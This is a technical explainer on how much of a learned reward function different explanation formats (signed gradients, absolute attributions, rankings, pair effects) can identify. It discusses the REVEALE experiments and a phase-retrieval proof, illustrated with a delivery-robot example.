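# Which reward parameters an explanation format can and cannot identify

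## What it means for an explanation to determine a reward

A reward function gives a number to every situation that an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can get into. The agent should seek out situations with higher numbers. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, so what a well-trained agent does depends heavily on its reward function. Engineers can seldom write a good reward function by hand for a complicated task, so they often have the agent learn one from a person's demonstrations or from a person's comparisons of different behaviours.

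A learned reward can fit all of its training data and still be wrong. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) describes a self-driving car trained on data in which a driver stops for people crossing the road with dogs. Dogs never appear alone in the data, so a reward for stopping for pedestrians with dogs fits as well as a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs. A car that learns the narrower reward may not stop for a stray dog. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives a household example. Someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and passing a nearby laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup.

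One remedy is to show people what the agent has learned. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people teach an agent faster and better when they can see the gaps in its understanding of what they want. But an explanation is usually a summary, and two different rewards can have the same summary. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, we can ask how much of the reward a person can work out from an explanation.

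### States, features and weights

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy π is a rule for picking actions. The return of a path is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

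A feature is a measurable property of a state, and φ(s) is the list of all the feature values in state s. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The numbers w are the reward weights, one for each feature. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an expert, such as a driver, as maximising a reward of this form, and Merker and colleagues still use it in 2026. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, point out that linearity is not restrictive, since the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state. But this moves the difficulty into the features, because a weight of 3 explains very little if nobody can interpret the feature it applies to.

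Suppose a delivery robot has four features: whether it has just handed over the parcel (weight 6), each minute the delivery takes (−1), each person it startles (−4), and the fraction of battery charge left at the hand-over (2). Its weight vector is then w = (6, −1, −4, 2). The robot has three options, and we ignore discounting to keep the arithmetic short.

| Option | Parcels delivered | Minutes | People startled | Charge left at hand-over | Return |
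|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the courtyard | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Along the corridor | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each return is the weighted sum of the feature totals in its row. In general, for any linear reward, the expected return of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the policy's expected feature totals, discounted if applicable. The courtyard is optimal here. The corridor's return is 4.6 before the penalty for startling the person, so the courtyard stays optimal for any startle weight below −2.2 if the other weights don't change.

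### Explanation formats and consistent sets

An explanation format is a fixed rule that turns a reward into what a verifier sees, the verifier being the person or program that must judge whether the reward is acceptable. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write an explanation of a model f as E(f), or as E(f, x) when it also depends on the input x. Mahmud and colleagues do the same for rewards, with a state in place of the input. The survey by Subhash and colleagues also sorts the scores that explanation methods attach to features. Some methods allow negative scores and others do not, a ranking keeps only the order of the scores, and sparse methods keep only some of the features. For the delivery robot the outputs would look like this:

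| Format | Output for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Signed weights | parcel +6, minute −1, startled −4, battery +2 |
| Absolute attributions | parcel 6, minute 1, startled 4, battery 2 |
| Ranking of features by signed weight | parcel, battery, minute, startled |
| Ranking of features by size of weight | parcel, startled, battery, minute |
| Sparse summary, two largest weights | parcel +6, startled −4 |
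| Ranking of outcomes | courtyard, corridor, dock |

Suppose the format is E and the verifier reads the output e. The consistent set is

C(e) = {w : E(w) = e},

that is, every reward that would have produced the same output. If the format also takes a state, the verifier can ask about several states, and the consistent set contains the rewards that match all of the answers at once.

Brown and colleagues use a set of this kind for behaviour, the consistent reward set, which contains all rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. For a linear reward, it is an intersection of half-spaces. For example, someone who watches the delivery robot choose the courtyard over the corridor learns that w·(μ(courtyard) − μ(corridor)) ≥ 0, which simplifies to 2w₂ − w₃ − 0.1w₄ ≥ 0. Comparing the courtyard with the dock gives w₁ + 5w₂ + 0.7w₄ ≥ 0. Infinitely many weight vectors satisfy both inequalities,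 including w = 0, under which every policy is optimal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shift in recent research from learning a single reward to learning the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

Mahmud and colleagues define their "explanation-consistent" set slightly differently, as all rewards whose explanations a human tester approves. The two definitions match when the tester approves exactly one explanation for each state. A tester who approves several produces a larger set.

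Research on other kinds of models has run into the same problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), on vision models, treats it as a defect when two models trained on the same task share an explanation for an input but make different predictions about it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines the reverse case, where one trained network has many incompatible explanations that all meet the same standard of validity. That gives a reason to doubt whether an explanation is the right one, whereas a large set of rewards consistent with an explanation is a problem even when the explanation is not in doubt.

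### The invariance partition

Two rewards that produce the same output have the same consistent set, so a format divides the space of rewards into non-overlapping cells, one for each possible output. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this the invariance partition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where they introduced it to study training data. They model a data source as a function f of the true reward. Even with unlimited data, a learning algorithm can at best find some reward in the same cell as the true reward. The definition applies unchanged to explanation formats because it doesn't require f to be a data source.

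One way to describe a cell is by the transformations that turn one reward in it into another. Skalse and colleagues say that f *determines R up to T*, where T is a set of transformations of rewards, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) holds exactly when some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂. Proving this requires showing both that the transformations in T leave the output unchanged and that any two rewards with the same output are related by one of them. The first part alone shows only that the ambiguity is at least as large as T, and it could be much larger.

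A simple format might divide each weight by the sum of the absolute weights and print the results as percentages. For the delivery robot, that sum is 13 and the percentages are: parcel +46%, minute −8%, startled −31%, battery +15%. Doubling every weight doesn't change them. Conversely, if w and w′ have the same percentages before rounding, then w′ = c·w, where c is the ratio of their sums of absolute weights and is therefore positive. So the format determines every non-zero w up to positive scaling.

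Behaviour narrows down the reward less when the reward can be any function. The best-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state. Along a path that starts in s₀, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀) in the infinite sum. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so preferences between policies don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses actions at random but favours better ones exponentially, determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that preserve every action's expected reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise concludes that expert behaviour alone determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Fixing the features removes most of this freedom, since a shaped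 reward is usually not a weighted sum of the same features. For a linear reward, the remaining ambiguity is about w.

Now let g be whatever the verifier wants to work out from the reward. The format f is good enough for g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

Rewards that produce the same explanation must also be equivalent for the verifier's purpose. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and say that f is no more ambiguous than g. Each cell of f fits inside a single cell of g. The order is partial because two formats may each separate rewards that the other groups together.

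Processing an explanation further cannot reduce its ambiguity about the reward. Suppose a program turns the output E(w) into a bar chart, a ranking or a paragraph of plain English, and call that step h. If E(w₁) = E(w₂), then h(E(w₁)) = h(E(w₂)), whatever h is. Rewards that share an explanation therefore also share the result of h, and h may give the same result for rewards with different explanations. For the delivery robot, one can compute the ranking by size from the absolute attributions, so two rewards with the same absolute attributions also have the same ranking by size. A cleverer reader or a better visualisation cannot shrink the consistent set without information from elsewhere, such as the training data or another explanation.

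Conversely, when f ≤ g, the verifier can in principle compute g from the explanation alone by applying g to any reward in the consistent set, because g has the same value for every reward in that set. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the facts that follow from the order. This result does not establish how hard the computation would be.

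### Three things a verifier may want

A verifier might want the exact weights. Then g(R) is w itself, and every consistent set must contain only one reward. This requirement makes sense for an engineer who plans to edit individual weights, but it is probably stricter than most other people need.

A more common goal is to know that the reward leads to the same optimal behaviour as the intended one. Multiplying w by a positive constant c doesn't affect this, because it multiplies every policy's return by c and so doesn't change which policy is best. Abbeel and Ng showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward.

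Two rewards can produce "the same behaviour" in the sense that they have the same optimal policies, or in the stronger sense that they put all policies in the same order, a distinction Skalse and Abate draw. If the delivery robot's startle weight changes from −4 to −10, the courtyard still ranks first with 2.4, but the corridor drops to −5.4 and now ranks below staying in the dock. A robot that reliably finds the optimum behaves identically under both rewards. Real training doesn't guarantee that a robot will find the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. The order also matters when the environment changes. If someone locks the courtyard, the robot with weight −4 goes down the corridor and startles a person, while the robot with weight −10 stays in the dock.

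The least demanding goal is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reward is acceptable. Brown and colleagues study this question without trying to recover the robot's exact reward. They count a robot as aligned when every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's, and they call the rewards that meet this condition the aligned reward set. Exact weights determine the optimal behaviour, which is enough to determine this kind of verdict. Optimal behaviour is no longer enough if the verifier has a rule about the weights themselves. A safety rule that requires a startle penalty of at least 5 would reject the robot with weight −4 and accept the one with −10, even though both take the courtyard.

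The size of a format's consistent set can be a misleading measure of the format when the goal is anything short of recovering the exact weights. Mahmud and colleagues measure reward ambiguity this way, by the number of rewards in the set or by its volume. The positive multiples of w form an infinite set, yet they all order policies the same way. The set {w, −w} has only two members, but −w reverses the order, so the delivery robot would score higher by staying in the dock than by delivering anything. Skalse and Abate make a related point about straight-line distance, since a reward and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart while ordering all policies alike, and a tiny reward and its negative are close together but order policies in opposite ways.

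The condition f ≤ g requires a format to work for every possible reward, but a format that fails it can still settle a particular case. To judge one robot, a verifier only needs all the rewards consistent with that robot's explanation to give the same verdict. Suppose a format prints the delivery robot's other three weights exactly but rounds the startle weight to the nearest whole number, and the verifier accepts any reward that sends the robot through the courtyard. A printed −4 covers true weights from about −4.5 to −3.5, which are all below the threshold of −2.2, so the verifier can accept. A printed −2 covers weights from about −2.5 to −1.5, which lie on both sides of the threshold, so the verifier can't decide.

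### Assumptions behind the definitions

All this assumes that the verifier knows the features and what they measure. Merker and colleagues similarly assume a given set of candidate features, which people may write by hand, learn from data or obtain from a language model. If the robot's reward also depends on a feature missing from the list, the consistent set may not contain the true reward.

The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that the system computed it correctly from the reward it actually uses. Subhash and colleagues define faithfulness more broadly, as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision process. A faithful explanation never rules out the true reward, as an unfaithful one can, but it may also fail to rule out many false rewards.

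There is also no noise, because the verifier sees the exact output. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues similarly assume unlimited data, which no real project has. But they also show that random errors in people's comparisons can sometimes carry extra information about the reward.

Finally, the verifier has to know which format produced the output. Skalse and Abate treat the corresponding problem for learning algorithms as misspecification, where an algorithm assumes that its data came from f when they came from another function. The delivery robot's absolute attributions are a list of positive numbers, and someone who mistook them for signed weights would conclude that the robot earns a reward of 4 for each person it startles.

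## Signed gradients compared with absolute attributions in the REVEALE experiments

In 2023 Mahmud and colleagues measured how much worse an agent performs when the explanations it learns from give attributions without signs. They call their framework REVEALE, short for reward verification and re-alignment using explanations, and introduce it with the example of the self-driving car whose training data contains dogs only alongside pedestrians.

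### Four rewards that fit the same data

At least four rewards fit the car's training data equally well, and the intended one is the reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs. Read literally, the four rewards would make the car stop in different situations:

| Reward for stopping for | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | stops | stops | drives on | drives on |
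| Pedestrians with dogs | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| All objects | stops | stops | stops | stops |

The data covers only the first of these situations, where the rewards agree. Mahmud and colleagues point out that demonstrating the missing situations is often infeasible or risky, so they have the car explain its reward in a situation the data does cover. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give a numerical example in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, where a car has learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs. When asked about a dog accompanied by people, the car reports a reward of −0.1 and four scores: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the combination and 0.1 for other objects. A tester who wants the car to stop for stray dogs can see that 0.15 is too low, even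 though the data contains no stray dogs.

All four scores in this example are positive, so they would look the same in a format that drops signs. The formats differ only when some scores can be negative.

### Learning, explaining, correcting and updating

REVEALE starts from pairs of trajectories, a trajectory being the sequence of states that an agent passes through. Someone has ranked one trajectory in each pair above the other, and neither has to be a good performance. An existing method called BREX then gives every candidate reward a probability. If trajectory τ ranks above τ′, the likelihood of that ranking under a reward R is

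exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + exp(βR(τ′))),

where R(τ) is the total reward along τ and β expresses how reliable the rankings are. Take the delivery robot, whose courtyard route has a return of 2.4 and whose corridor route has 0.6. With β = 1, a ranking of the courtyard above the corridor has a likelihood of about 86% under the robot's actual reward. If the startle weight were +4 instead of −4, the corridor would be worth 8.6 and the likelihood would fall to about 0.2%.

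The agent picks the most probable reward and must justify it to a tester. For each test state, it shows the tester the state's reward and a feature attribution. The test states come from the training trajectories, and the tester may choose them or have them drawn at random.

If the tester approves an explanation, the algorithm stores it as correct. If the tester rejects it, they can supply the attribution that the intended reward would have produced, which Mahmud and colleagues call an oracle explanation. Or the agent can draw another reward from its probability distribution and explain it, and the tester ranks the two explanations. If the tester can't tell which is better, the agent can offer more.

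In the update step, each piece of feedback becomes a constraint on the reward. If the feedback is an oracle explanation, the reward's own explanation must be at distance zero from it. If the feedback is a ranking, the reward's explanation must be closer to the winner than to the loser. The algorithm gives probability zero to every reward that breaks a constraint and leaves the relative probabilities of the others, which come from the trajectories, unchanged. It then picks the most probable remaining reward and returns to the tests, stopping when a reward passes all of them. In an earlier workshop paper, *REVEALE* by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, the algorithm also stores the best reward so far, scored by how well it fits the rankings and how closely its explanations match the feedback.

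Mahmud and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, only rewards consistent with all the rankings and all the approved explanations keep any probability. The algorithm therefore ends with a consistent reward, but it may not be the intended one if other rewards are also consistent. The explanation format affects how many rewards are consistent.

### What one correct explanation leaves open

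The study uses three kinds of attribution. The first, "gradient as explanation", is the derivative of the reward with respect to each feature. The second, which the study calls a saliency map, is the absolute value of that derivative. The third, LIME, samples states near the one being explained, fits a linear regression to their rewards and reports the coefficients.

For a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s), the derivative with respect to feature i is wᵢ. The signed gradient is therefore w, and the absolute gradient is |w|, the vector of weight magnitudes. LIME also returns w, because a regression on an exactly linear function recovers its coefficients. None of these attributions depends on the state, so explaining a second test state adds no information.

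Proposition 2 in the paper, the first of the two contrasting results, shows that one signed-gradient explanation from the oracle removes all the ambiguity. The oracle explanation is the intended weight vector w*, and a reward with weights w has the same explanation only if w = w*, so the consistent set has one member.

This is exactly right if the algorithm measures distance as the length of the difference between two vectors. But Mahmud and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares only directions, both when discussing the result and in their experiments with linear rewards. A non-zero w then passes whenever it points the same way as w*, so the explanation determines the reward up to positive scaling. Positive scaling does not change which policies are optimal.

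Proposition 4 covers absolute gradients, where the oracle explanation is |w*|. A reward is consistent with this explanation if |wᵢ| = |w*ᵢ| for every feature. Each weight can be positive or negative, so with d features there are at most 2ᵈ consistent rewards.

We can replace this upper bound with an exact count of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of non-zero weights in w*. If w*ᵢ = 0, then wᵢ must also be 0. Otherwise, wᵢ can be either w*ᵢ or −w*ᵢ, regardless of the signs of the other weights. The consistent set for a reward with twenty non-zero weights therefore has more than a million members. In the terms of the previous section, absolute attributions determine a linear reward up to sign changes of individual weights. Under cosine similarity, each of the 2ᵐ rewards again represents all its positive multiples.

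The delivery robot has four non-zero weights, so 16 rewards would produce the output "parcel 6, minute 1, startled 4, battery 2". Here are seven of them, with the returns they give to the two delivery routes. Staying in the dock always has a return of 0.

| Parcel | Minute | Startled | Battery | Courtyard | Corridor | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −4 | +2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Courtyard |
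| +6 | +1 | −4 | +2 | 12.4 | 6.6 | Courtyard |
| +6 | −1 | +4 | +2 | 2.4 | 8.6 | Corridor |
| +6 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −0.4 | −2.6 | Dock |
| −6 | +1 | +4 | +2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | Corridor |
| −6 | +1 | −4 | +2 | 0.4 | −5.4 | Courtyard |
| −6 | +1 | +4 | −2 | −2.4 | −0.6 | Dock |

The courtyard is best under four of the 16 rewards, the corridor under five and the dock under seven, so a verifier who wants the robot to take the courtyard can't reach a verdict. The verifier is supposed to check whether the reward penalizes startling people, so they can't assume that the 4 in "startled 4" is a penalty, even though most readers probably would because nobody would want to reward a robot for startling people.

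The same problem affects approval. A robot that has learned a startle weight of +4 prints exactly the absolute attributions the tester hoped to see at every test state, so it passes every test that relies on them. The tester can then reject it only on the basis of the trajectory rankings.

### Why saliency maps drop the sign

The practice of discarding gradients' signs comes from image recognition, where saliency maps show which pixels most affect a classifier's output. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It suggests this may be because a gradient's sign depends on context. For example, a ball has negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. Handwritten digits are always white in the standard dataset, so a positive gradient consistently counts in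 favour of the class.

Other researchers have objected to taking absolute values even for images. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) leaves saliency maps out of its comparison because the absolute value hides whether a feature is evidence for or against the output. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes drawing two maps, one for the positive gradients and one for the negative.

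Reward features are usually more like the digits than the balls. For example, startling more people should lower the reward on any route, so the sign has a stable meaning and hiding it has little benefit. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) plots signed gradients to help show how a reward learned from people's preferences may weight a feature wrongly. In one plot, the gradients are strongly positive for four features, including the last two joints of a robot arm. Absolute values would have marked the same joints as important without showing whether increasing their values raises or lowers the reward.

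### The experiments

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains. In each, the training data leave the reward ambiguous, and the test environments differ from the training environments in a way that exposes a wrong guess about the reward.

- WaterWorld has squares of ground and water, with a penalty for stepping into the water. The water is always in the same place during training and is scattered in the tests.
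- DogWalk is the car example. The features are the car's location, a human, a dog, a human with a dog, and harmless objects.
- LavaLand is a grid of different terrains in which lava never appears during training.
- AVNav is a route-planning task. The training roads with good mobile reception also tend to have a bad accident history.
- CoinRush rewards collecting coins and avoiding enemies, whose colours are fixed in training but vary in the tests.

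The first three have linear rewards. For the other two, the agent learned the reward with a four-layer neural network, using TREX instead of BREX. Each reported average covers 60 random seeds, with a new dataset generated for each seed.

Before testing the explanations, Mahmud and colleagues checked whether more trajectories would solve the problem by varying the size of the dataset from 2 to 2,048. BREX stopped improving at 128 trajectories and TREX at 1,024, because further trajectories from the same source contained nothing about the new situations. They therefore used 128 trajectories and 64 rankings of pairs of explanations for the linear rewards, and 1,024 trajectories and 256 rankings for the neural networks.

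Mahmud and colleagues then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how much of the true reward it collected in the test environments. The table below shows their averages. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for oracle explanations and the second is for ranked explanations. In the linear domains, the two results were identical.

| Domain | Policy trained on the true reward | No explanations | Signed gradients | LIME | Absolute gradients |
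|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | 2.00 | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −2.00 | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 |
| LavaLand | −2.50 | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 |
| AVNav | −3.58 | −6.20 | −4.08 / −4.41 | −4.29 / −5.07 | −4.94 / −4.51 |
| CoinRush | 29.34 | 0.00 | 29.34 / 29.11 | 29.34 / 29.34 | 28.34 / 28.57 |

With signed gradients, the agent came within 0.01 of the best result the true reward allows in all three linear domains. Absolute gradients did just as well in WaterWorld, recovered less than half of the loss in LavaLand, and made performance much worse in DogWalk. The worst DogWalk result was −23.0 with absolute gradients and −6.8 without explanations.

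When discussing how accurately the learned rewards rank 2,000 pairs of test trajectories, Mahmud and colleagues conclude that any of the explanation methods improves on learning from trajectories alone. Their DogWalk results for average reward contradict this. The workshop paper, which used 256 trajectories and slightly different domains, shows the same pattern. Its average reward in DogWalk was −13.50 with absolute gradients, −6.10 without explanations and −2.60, the optimum, with signed gradients.

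According to the paper, the absolute gradients in DogWalk and LavaLand identified dogs and lava as important, but the agent couldn't tell whether to seek them or avoid them. The paper doesn't explain why absolute gradients should do worse than no explanation. One plausible reason is that a large weight with the wrong sign does more damage than a missing weight. Suppose the intended weight is −a. An agent that has learned 0 is off by a, so its squared error is a². An agent that knows the size and guesses the sign at random is off by 0 or 2a, so its squared error averages 2a². The first agent runs into the hazard when it is in the way, while the second may seek it out.

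The LavaLand results with absolute gradients look like random guessing in the workshop paper but not in the conference paper. In the workshop paper, the average was −5.50, exactly halfway between the optimum of −2.5 and the worst observed result of −8.5. In the conference paper, the average and the worst case were both −5.50, so every run ended at about the same value, whereas random guessing would have made the results vary.

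Average rewards can hide dangerous behaviour, so Mahmud and colleagues also counted how often the agent kept away from water, lava, people and dogs. With signed gradients or LIME, the agent behaved safely in WaterWorld and LavaLand, but in DogWalk it ran into risks about 11% of the time with ranked feedback. With absolute gradients, it was safe only in WaterWorld. Without explanations, it failed in all three.

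The results from the two domains with neural-network rewards are harder to interpret. Mahmud and colleagues list AVNav among the domains where the sign is in doubt, yet dropping the signs worsened results only slightly there. With ranked feedback, absolute gradients even outperformed LIME. They attribute LIME's weaker result to its use of many neighbouring states, since an error in the feedback can spread to all of them. The proofs about w and |w| don't apply to these two domains, because the gradient of a neural network changes from state to state.

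### When the training data supplies the sign

Absolute gradients worked in WaterWorld because the rankings already determined the sign of the weight. During training, the water was always on the same squares, so a penalty for water and a penalty for those locations fit the rankings equally well. BREX often assigned the penalty to the location. But the rankings given to the agent placed trajectories through those squares lower, so whichever feature was responsible had to have a negative weight.

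A simplified version with two features shows how the rankings and the absolute attribution together identify the intended reward. Let w₁ be the weight of water and w₂ the weight of standing on one of the squares where the training water is. The two features always occur together in training, so the rankings imply only that w₁ + w₂ < 0. The intended reward is (−a, 0), and its absolute attribution is (a, 0). The attribution implies that w₂ = 0 and that w₁ is either a or −a. The rankings rule out w₁ = a, which leaves only the intended reward.

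In LavaLand, the rankings can't determine the sign of lava's weight. Lava never appears in the training data, so its weight never affects the reward of any training trajectory. The absolute attribution gives the weight's size, a, but the weight could still be positive or negative.

DogWalk is less obvious, since dogs do appear in the training data. Suppose that driving past a pedestrian has an intended weight of −5 and driving past a dog has −3, and ignore the other features. Pedestrians and dogs always appear together, so the rankings show only that the sum of the weights is negative. Of the four sign patterns, this rules out (+5, +3) and (+5, −3), which have positive sums. The intended pattern (−5, −3) sums to −8, but (−5, +3) also fits the rankings because it sums to −2. With those weights, the car is rewarded for driving past a dog that is on its own.

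Absolute attributions can be enough when the training data determines the sign of every feature that matters. They fail for features that never vary separately in the data, which are often the features someone is checking the reward for.

The tester also sees the signed reward of each test state, which could in principle help recover the signs of the contributions. Suppose the delivery robot has just handed over the parcel with 70% of its charge left, after a minute in which it startled nobody. The reward is 6 − 1 + 1.4 = 6.4. If the tester knows that the three contributions have sizes 6, 1 and 1.4, the reward determines all three signs, because no other combination gives 6.4. The startle feature is zero in this state, so the reward doesn't determine its weight. REVEALE's constraints use only the attributions, but using the reward values as well wouldn't have helped in LavaLand, because the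 test states come from the training data, where the lava feature is always zero.

### From simulated testers to people

The comparison between the formats is clean partly because the study is idealised. The domains are small proofs of concept, the testers are simulated, and the analysis assumes that all rankings are correct and that the agent and the tester measure the similarity of explanations in the same way. Real testers get tired and make mistakes. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud and colleagues leave guarantees that account for the tester's accuracy to future work.

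Oracle explanations rest on an especially strong assumption in the linear case, because a tester who can write down the correct signed gradient has written down the reward, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. Mahmud and colleagues describe this as an ideal setting and admit that such feedback is hard to collect outside simple domains. Ranked feedback matters more in practice, and encouragingly, it gave the same averages in all three linear domains. But it took 64 rankings to reach the best accuracy, even though the rewards had only a handful of features.

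*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) replaced the numerical attributions with natural language. Its system represents a preference as a weighted sum of named concepts, such as the safety or scenery of a driving route, and uses a language model to turn a person's comments into likely weights. The system chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty, whereas REVEALE relied on test states that a person had picked or that came up at random. The person can skip a question that is too hard, and the system takes this into account when it chooses the next one.

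Merker and colleagues tested a related idea on 12 people with a real robot arm. The robot named one feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked for three more demonstrations. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without giving a reason, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it would currently do. These are small changes in a small study, and the experimenters had made sure that the robot always named the right feature. Still, the robot's message contained even less information than an absolute attribution, since it had neither a sign nor a size. People could supply the direction themselves by showing the robot how to move.

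All these systems except MAPLE, which can add new concepts over time, need a list of features fixed in advance. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such list. In its example, a person repeatedly prefers that a robot pick up a large red box over a small blue one, which leaves it unclear whether size or colour matters. The person adds a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the system represents trajectories, and training favours rewards that account for the preference through differences along that direction. The learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods when the colours or other conditions changed. The reason identifies the feature and the preference supplies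 the sign, much as the two kinds of feedback did in WaterWorld.

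## Recovering signs from absolute values of combined features

In WaterWorld, the rankings provided the sign missing from the absolute attributions. Absolute values alone can also determine most of the missing signs if some of them describe several features together. Suppose a format reports absolute values of 6 for delivering a parcel, 4 for startling a person and 2 for doing both. The two weights must have opposite signs, because the combined value would be 10 if their signs were the same.

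### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering an unknown vector from the absolute values of its products with known vectors. It arises when an instrument records a signal's strength but not its phase. The survey *Phasebook* (2025) lists X-ray crystallography, astronomy and electron microscopy among the fields where this happens. The numbers in those fields are usually complex, and the phase is an angle. A real number has only two possible phases, plus and minus, so for real vectors the problem is to recover signs.

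A linear reward has the same form. The unknown vector is w, each known vector a lists some feature values, and the measurement is |w·a|. The list a can describe a single state, the feature totals of a whole route, or the difference between two routes. For two routes, the measurement gives the size of the difference in reward but not which route has the higher reward. Phase retrieval researchers study signals and images, but their theorems for real vectors hold for any w, so they can be used to judge reward explanations without new mathematics.

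No set of absolute values can distinguish w from −w, since |w·a| = |(−w)·a| for every a. Absolute values can therefore at best identify w up to a global sign, leaving only w and −w as candidates.

A format with one absolute score per feature uses the measurement vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, which mathematicians call the identity basis. Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues (2013) point out in *Saving phase* that this basis discards all phase information about the vector's entries. It can also leave the most possible rewards of any design whose signed measurements would determine w. With d features, the measurement vectors in such a design span the d-dimensional space, so d of them are linearly independent, and there are at most 2ᵈ ways to put signs on their measurements. Such a design therefore leaves at most 2ᵈ rewards, and the identity basis leaves exactly that many when no weight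 is zero.

### Seven numbers for the delivery robot

The delivery robot's weights are 6 for the parcel, −1 per minute, −4 per person startled and 2 for battery charge. Its four absolute attributions leave 16 possible rewards, one for each combination of signs. Suppose the format also reports three pair effects, each combining the parcel with one other feature.

| Pair | Effect if the signs match | Effect if the signs differ | Reported effect |
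|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel and minute | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Parcel and person startled | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Parcel and battery | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The battery weight must have the same sign as the parcel weight, and the minute and startle weights must have the opposite sign. Only (6, −1, −4, 2) and (−6, 1, 4, −2) fit all seven numbers.

The calculation works for any two weights x and y. Since (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, the three absolute values give the product

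xy = (|x + y|² − |x|² − |y|²) / 2,

and the sign of the product shows whether the two signs match. For the parcel and the startled person it is (4 − 36 − 16)/2 = −24. Alexeev, Bandeira and colleagues (2012), in *Phase retrieval with polarization*, use a complex version of this identity. They draw the single measurements as the points of a graph and the combined measurements as lines between them, then pass the phase from point to point along the lines.

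### The complement property

The pair effects work for this robot, but a verifier would want to know in advance whether a design will work for every reward. For real vectors, the exact test is whether the measurement vectors have the complement property, which means that however one splits them into two groups, at least one group spans the whole space. Bandeira and colleagues credit this test to a 2006 paper by Balan, Casazza and Edidin.

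**Theorem.** The absolute values |w·a₁|, …, |w·a_N| determine every w up to a global sign if and only if a₁, …, a_N have the complement property.

Suppose first that the property fails. Then we can split the vectors into groups S and T, neither of which spans the space. So some non-zero vector u is perpendicular to everything in S, and some non-zero vector v is perpendicular to everything in T. Take the rewards w = u + v and w′ = u − v.

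- For a in S, u·a = 0, so w·a = v·a and w′·a = −v·a.
- For a in T, v·a = 0, so w·a and w′·a both equal u·a.

The absolute values agree for every measurement. But w ≠ w′ because v isn't zero, and w ≠ −w′ because u isn't zero. The design therefore can't distinguish two rewards that differ by more than the global sign.

Now suppose that the measurements fail to separate some w and w′, where w′ is neither w nor −w. For each measurement vector a, the numbers w·a and w′·a are either equal or opposite. Put a in S if they are opposite and in T otherwise. Then w + w′ is perpendicular to everything in S, and w − w′ is perpendicular to everything in T. Neither of these vectors is zero, so neither group spans the space and the complement property fails. ∎

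The identity basis fails the test because if one group contains the parcel's vector and the other contains the remaining three, neither group spans four dimensions.

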